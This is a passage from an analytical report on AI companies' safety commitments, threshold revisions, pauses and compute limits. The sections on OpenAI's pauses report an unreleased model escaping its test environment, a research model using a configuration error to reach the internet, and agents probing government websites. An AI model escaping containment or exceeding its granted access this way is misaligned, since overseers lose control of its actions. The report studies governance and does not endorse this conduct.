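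A developer that mainly wanted to avoid its own thresholds would not have made most of these decisions, because it could have used the doubt as an excuse to wait. However, the response was manageable for the companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI both released their models with the extra safeguards and did not have to stop.

### Pressure to find that a model fell short

Anthropic's next thresholds, which covered models that could help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research, would have required much more. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky wrote that people generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers at that point. He saw no plausible way to achieve this in time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by restricting the models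 so severely that the effect would be similar.

According to Karnofsky, everyone knew that declaring a threshold crossed could be "extremely damaging to the company", because the policy would then require it to pause or slow down alone. He thought the public would gain little from this, since rivals would carry on and the evidence would be too uncertain to alarm governments. As a result, there seemed to be "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. People had the same reason to declare that safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

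He added that he did not think Anthropic had "actually made unreasonable calls", although he had felt the pressure himself. He also thought the demanding thresholds had failed to speed up safety work. Staff could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste resources, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

Karnofsky's account is good evidence that the pressure existed and of how it worked, because he was close to the decisions and a company gains little when a senior employee admits that its promises were distorting its risk assessments. But he had argued for about a year for replacing the old policy and led the work on its successor, so the account also supports his own case. GovAI's review repeats the point about incentives but takes it from Anthropic and Karnofsky, so it is not independent evidence.

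The report cannot establish whether the pressure changed any decision. People who read an ambiguous result generously usually believe they are being fair, so Karnofsky could be sincere and still be wrong. To show that the decisions were reasonable, an outsider with no stake in the outcome would have to judge the same evidence. His account also covers only Anthropic, and nobody with a similar role at OpenAI or Google DeepMind has published an equivalent.

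### A changing threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI research more often than any other. This threshold matters because models that speed up AI research could bring on every other danger before a company can prepare. The table shows the main versions.

| Version | What counts as crossing | What Anthropic undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025, lower level | a model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | make an affirmative case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels |
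| 2.1, March 2025, upper level | a model can dramatically accelerate AI progress | adopt safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | a model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | pursue goals in a published safety roadmap |
| 3.4, July 2026 | models can replace all research staff at competitive cost, or progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further | pursue security, monitoring and testing projects, and report on them |

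GovAI shows that in February 2026 Anthropic abolished its lower threshold (replacing a junior researcher) and kept its upper one (doubling the pace of the whole field), rather than moving a single threshold from one to the other. Anthropic's working definition of the upper threshold was already compressing two years of progress into one. Along with the lower threshold, the company abolished the duty to make an affirmative case, which it now only recommends in a similar form to the industry as a whole. It also dropped its promise to pause.

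Version 3.4 defines the pace more precisely. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of 9 in a year, doubled progress means it grows by a factor of 81, as it normally would in two years. The new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help, measured over at least three generations of models.

The second comparison rules out cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose chip shortages would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools bring it back to its old level. The tools have doubled the pace compared with what it would have been without them, but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI were merely offsetting a slowdown, there would be a strong argument for expecting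 the earlier trend to continue.

Anthropic also stresses that doubling progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, estimates that researchers must work some four to nine times as fast for overall progress to double. Progress depends on computing power as well as on better methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.

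On this rough model, a trigger based on productivity would fire much earlier. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Code is an imperfect measure of research, but the company would already have far exceeded a threshold of doubled output per engineer.

### From "not yet" to "met" in three months

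In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered its models up to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

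METR had access to the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

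METR also made its own measurement, for which its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. They estimated that scores on the company's combined index of capability tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

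It is unclear from these figures whether the pace had doubled. Cotra read them as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while a more cautious reader could say the best estimate was just short of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot look further. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers.

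Anthropic announced its change of view in its share-sale prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of the same paragraph. On 26 October the company warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though no current model had done so. On 10 November it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress.

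The wording of version 3.4 allows this, because the threshold is met when Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubled pace. The wording also explains why the determination in the prospectus does not contradict the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had published one day earlier. That document stated that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. That assessment covered one model, whereas the determination in the prospectus was about the pace of improvement across models, including future ones.

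Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The company did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, so readers cannot check the forecast behind its conclusion.

A company has mixed incentives when it makes a safety declaration in a prospectus. Securities law penalises hiding a material risk from investors, which favours candour. But investors may also be attracted by a company whose products are about to improve themselves, and IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) remarks that sceptics may dismiss such a statement as publicity. The same outlet, translating the version of 2 November, reports that Anthropic was considering revising its policy again to ensure that humans stay in charge of developing its most advanced models.

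### Learning or evasion?

The case that Anthropic's policy changes reflect learning rather than evasion starts from how little anyone knew in 2023. Karnofsky regarded the first policy as a draft and wanted people to judge each change on its merits. He argued that a rigid promise based on a poor forecast can lead a company to do the wrong thing. Anthropic records every change with its reasons, and some changes have made the rules stricter. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewer. A threshold that counts expected progress can also trigger before harm occurs. Anthropic eventually declared that it had met its threshold, which a company trying to evade its commitments would have avoided.

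The argument that Anthropic evaded its commitment rests on timing and on the company's power to rewrite the rule that binds it. Anthropic removed the junior-researcher threshold, along with the obligation attached to it, while its models were improving rapidly at research. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, one week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report. Anthropic had also changed an earlier threshold, which its first policy set for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024 it turned this threshold into a checkpoint that prompted more tests instead of stronger safeguards, explaining that such abilities did not justify ASL-3 after all.

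The November 2026 declaration is weaker evidence of good faith than it first appears, because by then declaring a crossing required no pause. Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once honesty had less severe consequences. That fits the theory of manipulated tests, in which a milder response produces more truthful reports. It also means that Anthropic became more candid about the threshold partly because it had reduced the consequences of crossing it.

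The July change looks more like learning from experience. It excluded cases of steady or slowing progress, but Anthropic's progress was speeding up, so the exclusion probably did not decide the August verdict. The February change is harder to excuse, because the company could have kept the lower threshold and the duty to argue that its models were safe, even if it could no longer promise to pause. GovAI nevertheless preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise Anthropic would not keep, and thought the company had always been unlikely to pause.

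Outsiders could more easily tell the two explanations apart if a company judged its next few models under both the old and new definitions. The rewording would have done no harm if the results matched, and any differences would show everyone which models it had let through.

Outside review has exposed weak reasoning without deciding whether a threshold was crossed. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR could identify gaps in the argument because it saw nonpublic material, but it had no power to change the classification.

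### Signs of bunching and early action

The figure of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 is the closest parallel in this record to the American budget forecasts that came in just under their deficit targets, but one number is very weak evidence of bunching. METR's later confidence interval was more than forty times as wide as the gap between 1.97 and 2, so an honest measurement could easily have fallen on either side. Anthropic's wording is more revealing, because it told the public that the factor was below 2 and kept the more doubtful version private.

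OpenAI's models "on the cusp" and Google DeepMind's models between two levels are also just below a threshold. But capabilities grow from one model to the next, so we should expect some models to fall just below a threshold even if every company is honest. Few of the thresholds are numerical, so we can't count how many results fall just short.

There is better evidence that companies prepare early. Google DeepMind sped up its work on safeguards after an early warning, and Anthropic and OpenAI adopted safeguards before they had proof of danger. None of these decisions shows a company rushing out a release to get ahead of a threshold. Anthropic did narrow its security standard in May 2025 and redefine the research threshold in July 2026, each shortly before a decision, but two cases are too few to show whether the timing was deliberate. A company has the most reason to revise a rule when it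 is about to apply it, whether it wants to correct the rule or avoid being bound by it.

How burdensome the required response is may explain these decisions more than the quality of the evidence does. Companies declared crossings on uncertain evidence when they could respond by adding safeguards to a product and still sell it. When the response would have been a long pause, the one company whose internal debate is public felt pressure not to declare a crossing, and it changed the response before any declaration. The theory of hidden crossings predicts this pattern, but the record is too thin to test it. It contains only a handful of decisions by three companies, and no company declared a crossing while doing so still required a pause.

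## What became of promises to pause

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, after almost two and a half years in which no model had required a pause. In November it delayed training its next model anyway, for its own reasons and at a time it chose. Policies and announcements cannot show whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise, because the promise was never tested.

### How the escape clauses widened

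Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic needed specific safeguards for each level of capability. It could not train beyond a level until that level's safeguards were ready, so it would have to pause if they were late.

Anthropic's original escape clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments. The clause that replaced it in October 2024 covered any rival whose weak safeguards posed a serious risk. It required Anthropic to press the American government to regulate, but not to consult governments before loosening its restrictions. This removed a chance for people outside the company to object before the safeguards weakened, since the lobbying could start afterwards.

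OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has a similar clause with more conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must confirm that a rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition sets a weak minimum, because OpenAI could easily meet it if the rival had almost no safeguards.

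Google DeepMind's 2025 framework treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. The company's adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt them too, so it has no need to invoke an exception.

| Policy | When the company may do less | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | extreme emergency caused by a reckless bad actor | consult governments |
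| Anthropic, 2024–25 | a rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | a rival has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | announce the change and stay safer than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | other developers do not adopt similar safeguards | nothing specific |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | unless it clearly leads, or all close rivals are demonstrably safe | explain the risks in a published report |

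Before version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's promise to pause applied unless a rival's behaviour suspended it. Now Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defined in February as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

In one situation, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. The policy requires no delay if the race is close and at least one rival is careless, or if Anthropic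 cannot tell whether this is the case.

That middle case is the most likely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Even if the clause applied, a lead that short would not add much safety. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and needs six months to contain the risk. After about three months of delay, its lead is no longer significant, and the clause lets it continue with the safety work half done. This may be the better choice if a careless rival would otherwise get there first, but it means the clause commits Anthropic to delay only while its lead is significant, even if the risk is not yet contained.

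### Recommendations, reports and goals

Anthropic now recommends to the whole industry the safeguards it once required of itself, and separately lists what it will do regardless of others. The two lists differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model show that even hackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, and that the developer's own chief executive could not get round the controls. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security projects, keep central records of all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. The plan does not set a level of security that Anthropic must reach before it trains the next model.

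The results go into *Risk Reports*, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The reports cover its public models and any internal model that adds significant risk, including any the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In each report, the company must discuss whether it has crossed a threshold, whether its safeguards meet the industry-wide standard for that threshold, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. This explanation replaces the halt that some crossings would once have required.

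The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and officials. These duties work somewhat like the penalty in the earlier escape-clause example, since they discourage the company from using the argument when it does not need it.

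Version 3.0 requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see almost everything. But they receive the report after the two officials have approved it, and they have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the decision.

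The other new document, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, lists goals that Anthropic describes as public but not binding. Anthropic will grade its own progress and "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it cannot meet it. If it misses a goal, it has to say so, but it doesn't have to stop training.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and more powerful models were available by the time a long laboratory trial ended. Second, governments had been slow to act and had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. RAND, an American research organisation, considers its top standard of security against state hackers "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will require help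 from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the old structure and written the still-undefined higher safeguard levels so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Karnofsky bases his case for the change on his experience at Anthropic, where requirements the company could not meet put pressure on its risk assessments, while the weapons target, which it could meet, led it to build safeguards. On this view, the Roadmap could produce more safety than the promise to pause, although it binds the company less.

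Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause, and that a rule is not a commitment if its author is free to rewrite it. Someone who joined Anthropic because of the promise, or who defended the company to sceptics on that basis, cannot easily undo that decision. The company therefore keeps the benefit of the promise after dropping it, which is a plain example of time inconsistency.

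Amodei's description of recruiting supports the point about reliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many of the people Anthropic hired joined because it was known for a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about this, so that those companies will copy the practice. If responsible practices attract staff and put pressure on rivals, a promise to pause probably did too.

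Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and an attentive reader could have known that the company's board might change it. But Anthropic had also presented the pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature, so people were not careless to take the promise to pause more seriously than the amendment procedure.

GovAI's reviewers began with a negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused alone, accepted its point about incentives, and valued the new reports and the franker account of what the company would do. Their argument is strong, since a promise that will fail under pressure can do harm by leading others to prepare less, but it does not answer the complaint about the years when Anthropic benefited from the promise.

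The unused escape clause also counts against Anthropic. Its main reason for the change in version 3.0 is the danger that a careful developer would pause while careless ones set the pace of development. The 2024 clause already covered that danger, and Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to conclude that a rival posed a serious risk and publicly admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become. To change the policy, it needed only its board's approval after consulting the Trust, and a new version can take effect on the day the public first sees it. When amending a rule is easier than invoking its exception, a company has little reason to invoke it. The US Congress likewise found it easier to replace its deficit targets than to accept the cuts they required.

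In Anthropic's defence, the clause depended on what rivals did, so it would not have helped with a requirement that was impossible to meet. That case would have needed a clause with a different condition, such as an outside security body finding that no company could meet the standard.

### What the law enforces

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises enforceable. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is complying.

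A company that cared only about money would not pause to avoid a fine of that size. Suppose a pause would cost $500 million in lost sales. Ten violations at the maximum fine would cost only $10 million. An official finding could do more damage than the fine by alarming customers and investors and giving staff evidence that their employer had broken its word.

Developers also control the wording of their frameworks. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, but they don't need the state's approval. When the Midas Project alleged in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex that OpenAI had breached this law, OpenAI responded with its own interpretation of its framework. An ambiguous trigger therefore weakens a legal duty as much as it weakens a voluntary commitment.

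Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework*. It calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says that other documents address the requirements of laws such as SB 53. Any promises a court might enforce are therefore more likely to be in the compliance framework than in the voluntary policy, which is better known and more ambitious. Separating the two leaves the company freer to set public goals, since a cautious lawyer would advise it to set fewer if missing one could bring a fine. But it also means that the law may do little to enforce the promises that outsiders care about most.

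The legislation Amodei proposed in November 2026 would go further by letting the government block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei also opposes letting companies use compliance as a shield against lawsuits, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees. A company that could still be sued would have a reason to be careful even where the written rule had a gap.

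### OpenAI's pauses after incidents

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026, both times after something went wrong. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its restricted test environment. The second pause became public on 25 September.

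OpenAI later attributed the second pause to a September incident in which one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI contained the incident, barred internet access and set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Early reports had linked the pause to agents that behaved unexpectedly on government websites, because OpenAI announced it only hours after disclosing those incidents.

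OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, six days after the announcement, but did not report this until 23 October. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company had said that it would resume "only when we are confident" of additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. That condition included no test that an outsider could apply. METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, and said in October that they had not verified the company's fixes.

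An incident has some advantages as a trigger. Whether a model has reached the internet is harder to dispute than what a test score means, and a developer cannot easily hide an incident that harms an outside organisation. But an incident trigger fires only after a safeguard has failed. It also gives the developer a reason not to look too hard for failures inside its own systems, unless someone else is monitoring them.

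### Anthropic's steps of 30 November 2026

StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces a passage by Amodei about a delay at Anthropic. He wrote that the company had recently decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He added that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay.

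Some news reports described this as a release delay, but Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models. It had found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports both steps, as well as Amodei's warning that the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

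Anthropic adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The wait would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could extend it.

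| Step | What starts it | What ends it | Rule or discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | an incident | OpenAI's confidence in its new safeguards | discretion |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | its decision to raise its standard | its satisfaction with progress, in January or later | discretion |
| Anthropic's pause in releases | its finding that its filters were inadequate | its finding that they are adequate | close to a rule, but it judges both ends |
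| Anthropic's 14-day wait | a new model that advances the frontier | the calendar | rule, adopted as an experiment |
| Proposed legal wait | a significantly more capable model | the calendar, unless an agency extends it | rule, with discretion to extend |

Only the two waiting periods have a trigger and an end that the developer does not decide case by case. Even there, someone must decide which models count, and the choice of baseline could create a loophole. Suppose a law counted a model as significantly more capable if it scored 10 points higher on some index than the model before it. A developer that had served a waiting period for a model scoring 100 could then train models scoring 104, 108 and 112 without waiting again. The unemployment look-back had the same flaw. If the law instead compared each model with the last one that had served a waiting period, the model scoring 112 would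 trigger a new wait.

A short wait of known length should at least be easy to keep. In the studies of trading halts, traders had the least reason to rush when they could wait out the halt, and 14 days is short compared with the time it takes to train a model. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, so people outside its management may be able to check whether it waits.

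Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the pretraining delay was a sacrifice. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using the time and computing power for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a pretence. The company's staffing is better evidence of real effort. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Its shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do the company much harm, though one morning's price is weak evidence.

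### How much time the delays buy

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic will lose control of its AI after six more generations of models, which he considers an optimistic guess. Six 14-day waits total 84 days. He also objects that Amodei wants a longer wait but will adopt it only if competitors do the same. Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

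The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much each step would delay automation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the results as medians with wide uncertainty. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, though the wording about significantly greater capabilities might not cover them all.

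The group's estimate of four weeks is much lower than Häggström's 84 days. The two figures have different end points, and Häggström also assumes that nothing useful happens during each wait. But a developer can continue its research with older models, so a 14-day wait should delay its progress by less than 14 days.

The same reasoning explains why the group estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Research continues during the delay, and the later training run can use what researchers learn. Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. The six weeks may still be worthwhile for the security work they allow, which is the reason Amodei gave for the delay.

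Amodei and his critics disagree about whether to pause AI development, as well as about the length of the wait. He believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he names no evidence that would change his mind, so this if-then commitment has no threshold. The AI Futures Project thinks that reducing the risk that far would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. It wants research on more capable AI to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate one.

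On 30 November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also called for limits. He wants a ceiling on how much smarter than people a superintelligent system may be, and the ceiling could rise as confidence in safety measures grows, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). The ceiling would depend on somebody's confidence, and so far companies have decided for themselves how confident to be.

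Amodei is open to limiting the computing power that developers may use for AI research, but he prefers to block the training or release of models that reach a threshold without matching safeguards, because this rewards a company for building the safeguards. His proposal would turn the original if-then commitment into law and let a public agency make the decision. The AI Futures Project supports giving the government that power, but expects the government's judgements to be disputed because the science of assessing risk is still weak. It would rather slow the field by capping the computing power used for AI research, which officials could measure without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

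## Compute, training loss and forecasts as trigger variables

Before a training run starts, a developer can estimate how much computing power it will use, but the developer cannot test the model's capabilities until the model exists. Two other trigger variables give early notice. *Training loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is available before the later stages of training, and a forecast can be made years ahead.

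Records from chip makers, AI developers and forecasters show how people respond to a published limit and how far off predictions have been. No developer has adopted a limit on training loss, so these records cannot show how developers would respond to one.

### Legal thresholds for computing power

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it, and must assess and reduce the model's risks. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate a model trained with less computing power as a systemic risk, or change the threshold.

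California's Senate Bill 53 uses a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs. A model below the threshold is not a frontier model under the law, regardless of its capabilities.

Better training methods make both thresholds less effective. Suppose the computing power needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year. A capability that takes 9 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in two years and about 3 × 10²⁵ in three, by which time a developer could reach it without coming under the Californian law. Lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of such progress, or only 17 months if AI tools raised the annual gain from threefold to fivefold.

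This erosion is already well advanced. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Some used far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there cautions that the largest Claude models may have used more, because the disclosure covers only "most" models.

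Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That would make the proposal more credible. But according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the investor David Sacks objected that a draft federal bill with this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including start-ups. As chips get cheaper, more small companies will pass any fixed threshold with unremarkable models, while the most efficient developers will build dangerous models below it.

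Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments and generate training data. A cap on a developer's total research compute, which the AI Futures Project favours, would therefore be harder to avoid than a limit on each run.

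### Chips designed to fit an export limit

A company can quickly redesign a product around a published threshold, as happened with American export controls on chips. From October 2022, selling a chip to China required a licence if the chip exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. The limits were 600 gigabytes per second for data exchange and 4,800 for performance, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

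Nvidia's A100 chip scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of its next chip, the H100. Both modified chips were legal, and Nvidia had reduced only the feature that its customers could most easily do without.

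The Commerce Department closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-speed condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also added limits on performance per square millimetre of chip, partly to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same computing power. A lower tier of controls began at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for denser chips.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, about 1 percent below the 2,400 limit. Its density was also just low enough. The limits did not cover memory speed, and the H20 had very fast memory, which is valuable for running AI models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well.

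AI developers could design training runs to fit a limit in the same way, but nobody appears to have measured whether runs cluster just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia publishes its chips' specifications, whereas developers usually keep their training totals secret. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more, which would make any cluster just below a threshold harder to detect. McCandlish's disclosure is not evidence of clustering, because efficient training would also produce totals below 10²⁶, and some of Anthropic's totals were far below it.

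### Perplexity and the proposal for shared limits

Training loss tracks capability more closely than computing power does, because it reflects better methods as well as bigger runs. During pretraining, the model reads text one fragment at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. If it always gives the correct fragment a probability of one in four, its *perplexity* is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If the probability is one in two, its perplexity is 2. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so using natural logarithms it would be 1.39 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

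Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using this measure across companies and published OpenAI's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), although they help competitors see where the company stands. According to overfeed.news (*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

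He suggested "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes this passage and notes that several OpenAI employees said it was not yet a specific proposal. Developers would have to agree on what satisfies the milestone, which will be harder than agreeing on a loss figure. A commenter on the post objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

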